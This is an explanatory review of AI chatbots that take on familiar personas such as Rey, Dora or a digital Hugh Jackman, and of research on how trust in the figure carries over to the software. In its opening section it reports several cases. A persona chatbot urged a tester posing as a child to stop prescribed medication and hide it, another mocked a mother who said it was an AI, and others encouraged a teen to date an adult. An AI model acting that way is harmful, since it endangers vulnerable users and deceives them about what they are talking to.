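# Familiar characters, celebrities and religious figures as AI personas: trust, misuse and remedies

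## Familiar personas for AI and how trust could pass to them

Companies, and often ordinary users, give AI chatbots the name, manner, voice or face of a familiar figure, such as a cartoon character, film star or saint. Character.AI, a website for chatting with such figures, hosted a chatbot that spoke as Rey, the heroine of the recent Star Wars films. In 2025 an adult researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl told it that she took medicine for depression. The chatbot encouraged her to stop, although she said a doctor had prescribed it, and suggested that she hide the pill after breakfast and pretend to have taken it.

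The exchange comes from *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a test by the family-advocacy group ParentsTogether Action of how the site's chatbots treated accounts registered to minors. Emma was not a real child, so the exchange doesn't show whether a real child would have obeyed, or whether Rey's name would have influenced that decision. The site now admits only adults to its chats, according to ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*. Its owner filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell its assets, as announced in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

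An AI system's persona is the identity it presents to its user through a name, manner of speech, voice or face. A familiar persona comes from a person, character, religious figure or brand the user already knew. Familiar personas raise concern because of trust transfer, in which people's trust in a known source carries over to something else that bears its name, face or voice. This trust may be deserved if the system is good, but it is unearned where it exceeds what the system's accuracy and conduct justify.

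### How a persona sits on top of a model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. To give it a persona, someone places instructions before the user's first message that describe the character's name, history, temper and way of talking. The model then replies in character. A picture may appear beside the replies. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a specific person, can read them aloud, and an avatar, which is an animated figure, can move its lips in time with the speech.

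Creating a familiar persona doesn't take much skill. On Character.AI, any user could create a character and publish it for everyone else. When researchers from ParentsTogether Action published one, it went live immediately, with no sign of a safety review. Some of the site's celebrity characters spoke in voices that the researchers called very accurate replicas of the real ones.

Almost all of that work goes into presentation. The model's accuracy depends mostly on its training, in which the character's maker has usually had no part. The persona can still affect the answers, because a model told to stay in character may say what the character would say and leave out a warning it would otherwise have given. A persona may therefore make a model worse, or occasionally better. Either way, users cannot tell from the face and voice which model they are using, how often it errs, or on what subjects.

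*Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021) describes a small pilot study that tested four personas on a single voice service, which answered farming questions in Hindi. All four gave the same answer to a given question. "Arun" was curt and "Suraj" was friendly, while "Raju" and "Rani" had cartoon faces and greeted people by name. Five people with little schooling and no experience of voice assistants tried all four. They liked Raju and Rani best, and said that the faces and personal greetings made the service feel more human and trustworthy. Yet whenever the system failed to understand a question, they gave it a low score for trust, whichever persona was speaking.

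Five users are too few to establish much, and none of the four personas was a figure they knew. Still, the result suggests that a persona can only do so much, because people seem to mark a system down for failures they can see. A fluent wrong answer is harder to notice. A Star Wars fan can tell within a minute whether the chatbot talks like Rey, but has no comparable way to check a statement about antidepressants, and may take a good imitation of Rey as a sign that the chatbot is also competent on antidepressants.

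### Consent, disclosure and reliability

Complaints about familiar personas tend to mix three separate questions. The first is consent, or whether the person portrayed or the character's owner agreed. The second is disclosure, or whether users know that the replies come from an AI and that the person portrayed has no part in them. The third is reliability, or whether the system is accurate and safe enough for how people use it.

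An AI persona can fail on permission, labelling or accuracy while meeting the other two conditions, as some invented cases show. Suppose a studio licenses a cartoon bear to a homework app, and the app labels the bear as an AI on every screen, but the bear gets one long division in five wrong. The children know they are talking to an AI, but they still learn bad arithmetic. Or suppose a fan builds a clearly labelled chatbot of a living novelist that answers questions about her books correctly, but doesn't ask her permission. The novelist has a grievance even though readers get good information. A bank might pay an actor for the use of his voice and give callers correct balances in it, but never tell them that the voice is synthetic.

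ParentsTogether Action could not establish whether the celebrities on Character.AI had agreed to appear there. Disney, which owns Star Wars, evidently had not agreed, since it sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. A tester posing as a 15-year-old boy told a chatbot of the American football player Patrick Mahomes that his mother thought it was an AI. ParentsTogether Action quoted the chatbot's reply that she "must be losing her mind". A notice elsewhere on the page that the character is an AI does little to counter a denial in the conversation. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised the researchers, made this point about products that mislead customers despite carrying a disclaimer.

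Disclosure would make little difference with Rey, because a 13-year-old presumably knows that Rey is fictional and isn't really writing the messages. A licence from Disney would not have improved the advice about the pills either. Meta's chatbots could use the voices of the actors Kristen Bell and John Cena, but a contract to use an actor's voice likewise doesn't affect the advice a chatbot gives. ParentsTogether Action's *Meta AI chatbots present grooming and sexual exploitation risks* (2025) describes how a tester posing as a 14-year-old was encouraged to go on a date with an adult.

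### Routes by which trust could transfer

Psychologists and marketing scholars had explanations for why people believe familiar figures long before anyone could chat with an AI imitation of one. Three of these explanations apply to AI personas, but their predictions differ slightly.

The oldest explanation is source credibility, which Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale developed in the early 1950s. In a 1951 experiment, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. Students were more likely to move towards an article's view when they trusted its supposed source, but the difference had gone about a month later. In *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley split credibility into two parts. *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children* (De Veirman, Hudders and Nelson, 2019) defines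 these as trustworthiness (honesty, believability and morality) and expertise (competence, knowledge and skill).

On this account, a persona should raise trust most where users credit the figure with knowledge. A famous surgeon's face should increase trust in medical answers but do little for tax advice. Even without medical standing, Rey could gain some trust from her reputation for honesty. A real surgeon's advice is backed by expertise, but a chatbot's answers don't gain that backing from the surgeon's likeness. Users who follow the sensible rule of believing experts would therefore misplace their trust without being careless.

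Grant McCracken, an anthropologist, argued in 1989 that credibility alone could not explain celebrity advertising. In his account, celebrities acquire meanings, such as toughness or elegance, from their roles and public lives. An endorsement passes these meanings to the product, and the buyer takes them on by using it. If this applies to AI personas, users will attribute the figure's qualities to the software, so a chatbot named after a brave and kind heroine will seem brave and kind. De Veirman and colleagues note that the fit between figure and product also matters, so a cartoon scientist should pass more of its qualities to a science tutor than to a banking app. A celebrity's scandal can also damage the brand.

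De Veirman and colleagues report that cartoon characters shift children's food choices, and that the effect is stronger for fatty or sugary foods than for fruit and vegetables. Food is very different from information, but the finding counts against assuming that a character's influence depends on the quality of what it promotes.

In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how audiences come to feel that they know the performers they see and hear in broadcasts, an "intimacy at a distance". In *Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers*, Tolbert and Drogos (2019) distinguish parasocial interaction, which is what a viewer thinks and feels during a programme, from a parasocial relationship, which is a feeling of friendship towards a media figure who does not know the viewer exists. Repeated exposure can build such a relationship. Both adults and children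 form these relationships, and Tolbert and Drogos cite work that links them to how trustworthy the figure seems.

If this is the main route, trust should depend heavily on how attached the user is and little on expertise, and it should exist before the chatbot's first reply. It might show more in what people confide and whose suggestions they follow than in their judgements about facts. A chatbot also changes the relationship Horton and Wohl described, because the figure on the screen now answers the user by name and at any hour. The bond is still one-sided, since the actor who played the part knows nothing of the user and the software is not the actor.

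Researchers could test some of these predictions against each other by giving children a science question and two chatbots that answer it, one speaking as a beloved but dim cartoon bear and the other as a professor they have never heard of. Source credibility predicts more trust in the professor, whereas attachment predicts more trust in the bear. On McCracken's account, the result would depend on whether the bear's associations suit the subject.

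All three accounts were developed for figures who are separate from what they recommend. A child can like a footballer who advertises a cereal and still dislike the cereal. With an AI persona, the user hears the recommender and the product as one voice. That could make transfer stronger, because the user has no separate object to judge, but it could also make it more fragile, because the familiar figure appears to make every visible mistake. It is unclear from theory which effect is larger.

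### When extra trust does net harm

Even when trust does transfer, the result need not be bad. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. A user accepts 60% of its answers without a persona and 75% with one, and is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers. With the persona, the user accepts 12 more right answers (60 instead of 48) and 3 more wrong ones (15 instead of 12). The persona therefore does net harm only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

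If the persona raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, the size of that rise cancels out of the ratio, and the break-even point is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, the break-even point is one. A more persuasive persona makes the total gain or loss larger but does not turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. The subject of the question can, because a wrong answer about the name of a spaceship does almost no harm, while the advice to Emma could have done harm far greater than four times the value of a good answer.

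The assumption that the user accepts right and wrong answers alike favors the persona. A fairly discerning user might start by accepting 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then become less careful because of the persona and accept 80% and 55%. Total acceptance still rises from 60% to 75%, but the user now accepts 8 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100, and the break-even ratio falls from four to about 1.1. To distinguish these two cases, an experiment has to measure how often people accept wrong answers, as well as how much they trust the persona overall.

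The other term in the sum, the model's own reliability, varies a great deal even among leading systems. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions across many fields and calculates what it calls a hallucination rate: of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. On the current version of the test, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm reported in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%.

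These rates matter for unearned trust because a model that declines to answer gives its user nothing false to accept. They do not measure how much a model knows. Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of questions it answered correctly. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a 4% rate and the other with 59%, and every guess counts as a wrong answer, the first gives fewer than two wrong answers and the second about 24. If the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often, as in the first example, the break-even ratio is about 37 for the first model and 2.5 for the second.

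The test uses hard questions, so everyday error rates should be lower. It also covers only factual recall, not conduct like the Rey chatbot's. Even so, a company could move a persona from one of these models to the other without changing its face or voice, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

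## Experiments with children and favourite characters

Psychologists could measure children's trust in cartoon characters before any child could talk with one. Usually, two speakers contradict each other, and the child says which one to ask and which one to believe. If the claims are about invented things, the child can judge them only by who is speaking, so a preference for the familiar speaker is a fairly pure case of trust transfer.

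Danovitch and Mills (2014), in *How familiar characters influence children's judgments about information and products*, used this method in three experiments with 125 children, almost all of them four years old. The 22 controls saw no characters. The other 103 children each picked a favourite from Dora the Explorer, Bob the Builder, the fish Nemo and the dog Blue, and all could name it. The psychologists had left out characters with a reputation for silliness, such as Patrick Star from *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They altered each favourite's picture to make a similar-looking but unfamiliar character called Pat. The Pat based on Nemo was a green fish with yellow eyes. An experimenter told the child that Pat came from a new show nobody had watched yet.

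### When a favourite gets things wrong

In the first experiment, 31 of 41 children said they would ask their favourite character which season is best for "flurping", a made-up activity. Pat and the favourite then disagreed about three other invented matters, such as whether zazz flowers are big or small. The children sided with the favourite on an average of 2.05 of the three, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing.

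The favourite character and Pat then disagreed three times about things that four-year-olds know. For about half the children, the favourite was right each time. For the rest, it made obvious errors, such as saying that grass is blue, and Pat was right. Those children almost never accepted the errors (an average of 0.10 times out of 3). When the experimenter asked who had been better at answering, all but one of them named Pat.

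The speakers then disagreed about three more invented matters. Children whose favourite had been right sided with it an average of 2.20 times out of 3. When the favourite had been wrong, the average was 1.42, which is statistically no different from guessing. The errors removed the favourite's advantage, but the children seemed unsure whom to believe rather than switching to Pat, who had just been right three times in a row.

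The groups were small. The fall to 1.42 is based on 19 children and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), although the difference between the two groups afterwards passed it (p = 0.013). Invented questions, such as those about zazz flowers, have no right answers, so the scores show which way a child leans when ignorant but are a poor measure of how many falsehoods the child would believe. Familiarity gave the favourite almost no protection when the children knew the answer, but a character whose errors they could not recognise would presumably keep its initial advantage.

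The second experiment replaced facts with matters of taste, because much of what characters tell children, especially in advertisements, is opinion. A new group of 42 children leaned towards their favourites about as much as the first group had. For 22 of them, the favourite then gave odd opinions, such as that birthday parties are boring. These children usually disagreed, but they sided with the favourite an average of 0.73 times in 3, more often than the first group had over factual errors. Even so, 14 of the 22 afterwards said the favourite had been better at answering the questions.

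Danovitch and Mills offer the charitable explanation that the children thought garbage really does smell good in Dora's world, or took "better" to mean more sincere. Either way, the children's overall judgment of the character did not match their judgments of its claims. A researcher who asks a child only whether a chatbot is good at answering questions may therefore be measuring how much the child likes it.

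### Wanting what a character is printed on

At the end of each session, the children chose one item from each pair of goods. One was new and plain, while the other was dirty and broken, such as a comb with missing teeth, but had a sticker of the child's favourite character. In the first experiment, the children chose the damaged item 67% of the time. Eleven control children, who saw the same goods without stickers, chose it 1.8% of the time. In the second experiment, the children chose even unusable items, such as a toy car with no front wheels, 32% of the time, compared with 2.7% among the controls.

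The third experiment dealt with some innocent explanations. Its 20 children had named their favourites about a week earlier, so they had not just declared a loyalty that they might feel bound to honour. The new goods now carried a patch in the character's colours, which meant that a bright sticker alone could not explain the choice. The objects were real, in shop-style boxes, and the experimenter promised that the children could keep what they picked. They picked the damaged item 74% of the time, against 5.5% in a separate control group, and 11 of the 20 did so on all ten occasions. (Every child in fact went home with the undamaged set.)

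Children's preference for their favourite character's goods did not seem to depend on how much they believed the character. In the first experiment, the correlation between believing the favourite and choosing its broken combs was −0.05 for belief before the character's errors and 0.005 for belief after them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations in the second experiment were similarly small. The random assignment gives stronger evidence. Hearing three errors removed the favourite's advantage in belief, but children who had just heard them still chose its damaged goods 3.47 times in 5, compared with 3.20 times for children whose favourite had been right.

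Two separate effects would explain this pattern: a readiness to believe the character, which responds to evidence of its accuracy, and a liking for anything with its picture on it, which apparently doesn't. However, the correlation comes from only 39 children, so its true value could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3. A belief score that runs only from 0 to 3 also tends to hide weak relationships. If the separation holds for chatbots, a child who has stopped believing a character may still want to talk to it, and teaching children to spot errors would limit their use of the chatbot less than one might hope. This inference is tentative until someone tests it with something closer to a conversation than an object such as a comb.

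Some of a favourite character's appeal to children is the appeal of cartoons in general. In *The influence of familiar characters and other appealing images*, Danovitch and Mills (2017) offered 92 three-year-olds similar pairs of goods, one item damaged and the other undamaged. When the damaged item had a picture of the child's favourite character on it, half the children chose it nine or ten times out of ten. Children chose it about half the time when it had a picture of an unfamiliar character or a star in their favourite colour, and the favourite's lead over the unfamiliar character was not statistically significant. When the favourite's picture was beside the damaged item instead of on it, children mostly chose the undamaged one. An AI persona is more like the picture on the item than the picture beside it.

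Food experiments show that a character can also influence how children judge taste. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a 2011 experiment in which children tasted cereal and rated it on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.70 when the box showed a cartoon character and 4.16 when it did not. Half the boxes bore the name "Healthy Bits" and half "Sugar Bits", and the healthy name scored higher, at 4.65 against 4.22. The name therefore affected the ratings as well as the picture, and even the boxes without a character scored well. In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences* (2010), children likewise preferred the taste of food from packages with characters and chose it more often as a snack. Taste has no right answer, so these results are more like those with the broken combs than those on whom children believe.

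### Rivals with expertise, and weaker favourites

Allison Williams and Judith Danovitch later tested familiar characters against a stronger opponent than Pat, whose only credential was three correct answers. According to the University of Louisville's *A matter of trust*, they showed 120 preschool children uncommon fruits on a screen. Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse, or Chase or Skye from *Paw Patrol* said one thing about a fruit, and a woman introduced as a fruit expert said another. Three-year-olds believed the character, while four- and five-year-olds believed the woman if they were convinced she knew more.

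The two explanations of trust transfer may therefore apply to different ages. Attachment fits the three-year-olds, while source credibility fits the older children, who gave the woman's knowledge more weight than the character's fame. In the 2014 experiments, then, four-year-olds may have relied on familiarity because they had no better clue. But a child talking to a chatbot at home rarely has an expert in the conversation to contradict it, and a four-year-old's respect for expertise doesn't help when the character is the only speaker.

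A later experiment, reported in *The influence of entertainment and brand characters on children's object preferences* (2024), did not find the original effect. In it, 66 children aged four and five compared a familiar character with a stranger called Jesse. The familiar characters came from three groups: Elmo and Daniel Tiger, who talk to their viewers on television; Elsa and Moana, who appear in films and do not address the audience; and the red M&M and Finn the Goldfish cracker, who advertise food. Only 36 of the 66 children (55%) would ask the familiar character about flurping, compared with 76 of 103 (74%) across the three experiments of 2014. The children sided with the familiar character on 56% of the invented claims, too few to rule out chance.

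The children paid far more attention to what was said than to who was speaking. When one speaker said that hoon flowers smell good and the other said that they smell bad, the children accepted the pleasant claim 80% of the time, whoever made it. This preference could have hidden a modest effect of familiarity, but Danovitch and Mills used the same sort of claims in their second experiment and still found the effect. *The influence of entertainment and brand characters on children's object preferences* suggests another reason for the different results, which is that children in the earlier work had first heard the characters make statements that the children could judge. That cannot explain the difference on the flurping question, which came before any such statements in 2014 as well.

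The limited choice of characters is a more likely cause. Each child in the 2024 experiment picked between two characters, and had to take the second if the first was unfamiliar, so many may have ended up with a character they merely recognised. However, the researchers also asked 17 questions about each child's parasocial relationship with the character, and the strength of that bond did not predict whom the child believed. This counts against the attachment explanation, though with 66 children divided among three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link.

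The results for damaged goods are harder to use. The paper reports that children chose the damaged item 51%, 55% and 59% of the time in the three groups but 43% overall, which cannot all be correct. Children did choose damaged goods more often when they had a character on them, as in the earlier work. Many wanted the damaged item even though they knew it was worth less. When asked which item people would pay more for, they named the undamaged one 77% of the time.

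### Learning arithmetic from Dora

A child's readiness to listen to a character can also be put to good use. The strongest evidence comes from *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (2020). Calvert, Putnam and colleagues built a game to teach the rule that adding one gives the next number, in which Dora the Explorer replied to what children said. Across three studies, 217 children, most of them aged four to six, helped Dora collect things for her cousin's birthday party. Three balloons would come down a conveyor belt, then one more, and Dora would ask what 3 and 1 make.

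A researcher, not an AI, chose Dora's replies from a set menu of keys while sitting behind a screen, out of the child's sight. This setup, which psychologists call a Wizard of Oz design, let the team study a responsive character before the technology could reliably understand small children. After a child's first mistake on a sum, the balloons slowed down and flashed. After a second, Dora counted along, and after a third, her monkey friend Boots gave the answer.

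Before playing, the children rated on a five-point scale how much they saw Dora as a trustworthy, cute friend who made them feel safe. In the first study, with 50 children, they reached the right answer almost six seconds sooner for each extra point on this scale. The time included any hints, so a slow score could mean that the child needed several attempts. When the team pooled the children from the other two studies who had played with the responsive Dora, the difference was about three and a half seconds per point. Both analyses left out children who already knew the rule. Children who answered more of Dora's number questions, correctly or not, were also faster, but chatting with her about favourite colours made no difference.

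These links with speed are only correlations. The researchers could not assign children to love Dora or be indifferent to her, and children who warm to a cartoon may differ in other ways, such as in confidence or how much educational television they watch. The researchers controlled for age where it mattered and for how much the children talked, but other differences could still explain the links. Dora was also rarely a child's favourite character, and no parent in the first study named her as the favourite.

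The second and third studies randomly assigned children to versions of the game, so they can support claims about cause. In the second, some of the 94 children played with Dora, and the rest heard a woman's voice with no character on the screen. Both versions responded to the child. Dora's presence made no difference to the children's speed during the game. Afterwards, an experimenter put real stickers and crayons into a bag and asked four similar questions. The children who had played with Dora answered an average of 0.49 more questions correctly. This modest gain is useful because children this age find it hard to apply a lesson from a screen to real objects, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming (p = 0.04).

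In the third study, all 73 children saw Dora on screen, but she responded to only some of them. The unresponsive Dora asked her question, waited, and carried on regardless, as she does on television. Children with the responsive Dora solved an average of 0.68 more of the four problems with real objects. They also answered 92% of her number questions, against 70% in the other group, and Calvert and colleagues estimate that this extra talk accounts for part of the gain. That estimate is again correlational, because nobody randomly assigned children to talk more. The responsive version also corrected mistakes, gave hints and lasted about two and a half minutes longer among the children who had something to learn, so patient tutoring from any source might have worked as well.

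Neither randomised comparison isolated familiarity. The second study compared a familiar character with no character. A cleaner test would have compared Dora with an unfamiliar character who spoke the same lines. In an older experiment that Calvert and colleagues cite, toddlers who watched Elmo put objects in order of size learned to do it better than those who watched an unfamiliar character called DoDo. In two further experiments, toddlers who had first played for three months with a new puppet or toy character learned more from it than toddlers who had never met it. A company could therefore build this advantage for its own character without licensing one like Elmo.

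All these characters taught correct lessons. The questions in Dora's game had fixed answers, and the hidden researcher could tell right numbers from wrong ones, so extra trust in Dora could do little harm. The Dora studies are good evidence that a character can help a reliable program teach, but they don't show what happens when the program is unreliable.

### Voice assistants and chatbots that children build

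Research on real AI products has mostly not used cartoon characters. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are still familiar personas to a small extent, because many children know them by name before they can read. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six whom they would consult on questions such as why it rains, and whose explanation they preferred. The alternative to the voice assistant was "a child like you" in the first experiment and a teacher at the child's school in the second.

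One of the two always gave a real explanation, for example that clouds fill with water and get too heavy. The other gave circular explanations, for example that it rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet. Most children preferred the assistant to both the other child and the teacher, and one thought it "more smarter than five billion teachers". Children also tended to rate the assistant's explanations as very good even when they were circular.

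Haber and colleagues conclude that children trusted the assistants regardless of the quality of the explanation. That holds for the first experiment, but only partly for the second. Across the five questions each child was asked, children were more likely to favour the assistant over the teacher when it gave the real explanation. Six-year-olds also leaned further towards the teacher than four-year-olds did. Even so, when the teacher gave real explanations and the assistant gave circular ones, the children were evenly divided on which was better at answering science questions.

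It is impossible to tell how much of this is trust in a machine and how much is trust in a familiar name, because the experimenter used whichever assistant the child knew most about, while a picture of an unnamed person stood for the teacher. The experimenter also read every explanation aloud over a video call, so no child heard a device speak. A child who accepts a circular explanation, such as that it rains because water falls from the sky, learns nothing but does not acquire a false belief.

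Children in another project did receive false answers. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners in American school and holiday programmes built chatbots on current language models. The 76 youngest, in second and third grade, photographed toys and turned them into talking characters. If a child's instructions were vague, the software secretly rewrote some replies to be fluent but wrong, because the researchers wanted the children to run into errors and deal with them.

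Some answers about what makes a chatbot trustworthy had little to do with accuracy. Of 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds made, ten were meant to give wrong or nonsensical replies. One pupil, who had made two chatbots, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do, although one was meant to mislead. The younger groups also made their chatbots sound more confident than the 14- to 18-year-olds did, and nobody in the youngest group chose the lowest confidence setting. Age may not explain these differences, because each group had its own course, timetable and version of the software.

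One teacher's anecdote bears more directly on familiar personas. Her class had made a chatbot of a character from a story they all knew, and a pupil said they couldn't trust him because he eats everyone's picnic in the story. The child was judging the software by the character's behaviour, much as McCracken's account of celebrity meanings would predict, and in this case the association produced distrust. However, this is a single remark reported second-hand. The researchers did not interview the youngest children or ask them directly about trust, so nobody knows whether the pupil's classmates believed the chatbot less when it answered questions unrelated to the story.

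None of these experiments combines a favourite character with a modern chatbot that makes mistakes. Danovitch and Mills used characters that made mistakes, but the mistakes were about grass being blue, and an experimenter spoke for the characters. Dora replied to children, but a person controlled her replies and she made no errors. The voice assistants had no character beyond a brand, and the studies of talking toys did not measure what the toys' makers believed.

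Ozturk and colleagues propose letting children compare a "nice" chatbot that gives wrong answers with a "cold" one that gives right answers. That would make a good lesson, but as an experiment it would change manner and accuracy at the same time. In a cleaner design, a favourite character and a similar-looking stranger would give the same mixture of true and false answers, on subjects where a child cannot see the error. Researchers should count how many true and how many false answers the child accepts from each, then ask separately which of the two the child would like to talk to again.

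## Experiments with adults and familiar faces and voices

Experiments with adults have come closer to the AI personas that companies sell. In several, an AI or a human operator controlled a digital twin, which is an animated likeness of a real person.

*Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with customer-service agents made to resemble celebrities. People judged an agent more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it resembled a celebrity, and they engaged with it more, whether an AI or a human controlled it. The likeness did not improve the agent's performance.

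*Celebrity at Your Service*, a 2023 conference paper on the same idea, used a digital twin of the actor Hugh Jackman. The researchers made it with neural rendering, in which a trained network generates the image of a face. They measured three parts of trustworthiness: ability (whether the agent can do the job), benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity (whether it is honest). Users who perceived the agent as a celebrity rated it higher on all three and were more inclined to use the service.

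The rating for ability is the surprising one, because nothing in Jackman's films suggests that he could sort out a billing error. The source-credibility account therefore doesn't explain why people would think him good at it. A better fit is a halo effect, in which people with a good overall impression of someone tend to rate that person's particular qualities more highly, including ones they know nothing about. If that happened here, a company could make its software seem more competent without matching the celebrity to the subject.

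### Forgiving a star's mistakes

In theory, a familiar face could either soften people's reactions to an AI system's mistakes or attract blame for them. In the Jackman experiment, customers forgave a celebrity agent's mistake more readily than an ordinary agent's. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that a celebrity's likeness reduced negative reactions to errors. By contrast, four-year-olds made almost no such allowance when a favourite character told them that grass is blue.

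This tolerance is not necessarily bad. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that celebrity can buffer against it. Two agents that perform equally well deserve equal trust, so some of the customers who trusted them differently must have been wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which ones. If customers were too harsh on the ordinary agent, Jackman's face may have brought them closer to a sensible judgement.

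A customer also has to notice a mistake before forgiving it, and a child might not have noticed the mistake in Rey's advice about antidepressants. The forgiveness results are more relevant to whether users keep relying on a system after they catch an error.

Alan Dennis, one of the researchers behind *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, and his team also tested the digital Jackman with a message about skin cancer. The experiment, described in the University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service*, compared him with a non-celebrity digital human. Both the celebrity and the chance to interact with him increased people's trust in the message and their enjoyment of it. People who trusted the message more were also more inclined to follow its advice, for example by getting a skin check.

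Jackman has spoken publicly about having skin cancers removed, which gives him some credibility on this subject that he lacks in customer service. The result may therefore reflect both his celebrity and his fit with the message. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, and many people who intend to book a skin check never do. As with Dora's arithmetic, the extra trust was probably useful here because the advice was sound. Such trust can also be misused, and *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, from Dennis's group at Indiana University, lists user manipulation among the ethical concerns its studies raised.

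### Celebrities, experts and a known professor

*How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) distinguished emotional trust, roughly a feeling of security and goodwill towards the adviser, from cognitive trust, a judgement that the adviser is competent and reliable. The study compared three kinds of digital human recommending products: a celebrity's twin, an expert's twin and a realistic figure not modelled on a particular person.

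Compared with the invented figure, celebrity twins made recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, while expert twins did so through both kinds of trust. This is close to what the older theories predict, with attachment accounting for most of the effect for celebrities and source credibility adding to it for experts. The result also suggests that an expert's likeness could be more hazardous than a film star's, since it gives people a reason to believe that the answers are correct.

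The advantage depended on the digital human's intelligence. When it was high, both kinds of twin earned more emotional trust than the invented figure, and the expert earned the most cognitive trust. When it was low, the invented figure earned more emotional trust than the twins, and identity made no significant difference to cognitive trust. Perhaps people expect more of a face they know and are disappointed when it converses unintelligently.

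This can be reconciled with the forgiveness that customers showed the digital Jackman if people excuse a celebrity's occasional mistakes but not persistent stupidity. In that case, a familiar persona would help least when the software is obviously bad and more when it converses well.

In *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*, Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026) had people talk in virtual reality to an agent that looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a professor they knew, and to one with a generic appearance. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, both agents had the same knowledge of game development. People still rated the agent resembling Howard as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

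Howard teaches game development, however, so the participants had good reason to think that he knew the subject, whereas the generic agent had no such record. The experiment therefore shows that software can benefit from a real person's reputation by using their likeness, but not how much of the effect came from familiarity and how much from expertise. To separate the two, researchers could have Howard's double answer questions about plumbing, or introduce the generic agent as a professor of game development. Williams and Danovitch did something like the latter with preschoolers when they compared cartoon characters with a fruit expert.

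Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, told Purdue Polytechnic that familiarity can quickly convey "a sense of trust and appropriate authority", which could help students, patients and bank customers if the agent's answers are good.

People respond to what an agent knows as well as to whom it resembles. *On the Intelligence and Knowledgeability of Virtual Agents* (Yang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the same laboratory, in which an agent's knowledgeability affected both how much people thought it knew and how much they trusted it.

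### When a familiar figure made no difference

Other experiments have found little or no benefit from familiarity. *How Life-like Digital Humans in Voting Advice Applications Can Stimulate Young Voters* (van Veggel, Liebrecht and Kamoen, 2025) reports two studies conducted before the 2024 European elections. They tested chatbots that answer questions about politics inside a voting advice application, a tool that helps people compare parties. Some versions had a well-known person as the avatar and others had an unknown one. The first study also included versions with no avatar. The well-known avatar did not improve students' evaluations of the tool or their political responses or behaviour. The first study had only 81 students, but the second had 199 and also found no benefit from giving the avatar expertise.

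The students already considered the chatbot a relevant source of information, so adding an avatar may have made little difference. Politics may also make people wary of a famous messenger. The results suggest that the effects found at a help desk may not apply to every other use.

One difference did appear in the second study, where students found the unknown avatars eerier than the well-known ones. If unfamiliar digital humans make people uneasy, a celebrity's digital twin will do better than an unknown avatar in the celebrity experiments even if people transfer no trust from the celebrity. Including a plain text chatbot, as the first voting study did, helps to separate the benefit of a famous face from the unease caused by an unknown one.

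Visual quality can also affect trust in the same character. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?*, showed 30 people several virtual versions of Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. Visual style affected how much they trusted him. Using a cloned voice instead of an ordinary synthetic one affected how familiar and realistic he seemed, but not how much they trusted him. With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect of voice on trust. Still, the results suggest that making a character more recognisable does not necessarily make people trust him more.

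Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) studied familiar voices in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*. In a pilot, 17 students rated their lecturer's personality from memory. They then watched clips of about 15 seconds in which a virtual character spoke once with a clone of the lecturer's voice and once with a stranger's. In the main study, 65 followers of two online content creators did the same for the creator they knew better. The researchers registered the main study's plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

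For each quality, the researchers calculated the distance between a participant's rating of the real person and of the virtual character:

*D* = |*R*(person) − *R*(character)|

The researchers counted it as transfer if the distance was smaller with the familiar voice than with the unknown one. In the pilot, the distance shrank for likeability and agreeableness. In the main study, it shrank only for extraversion (p = 0.041), while likeability, agreeableness, competence and trust showed no significant change. The extraversion result is weak because the researchers tested eight qualities. If a clone affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about one in three.

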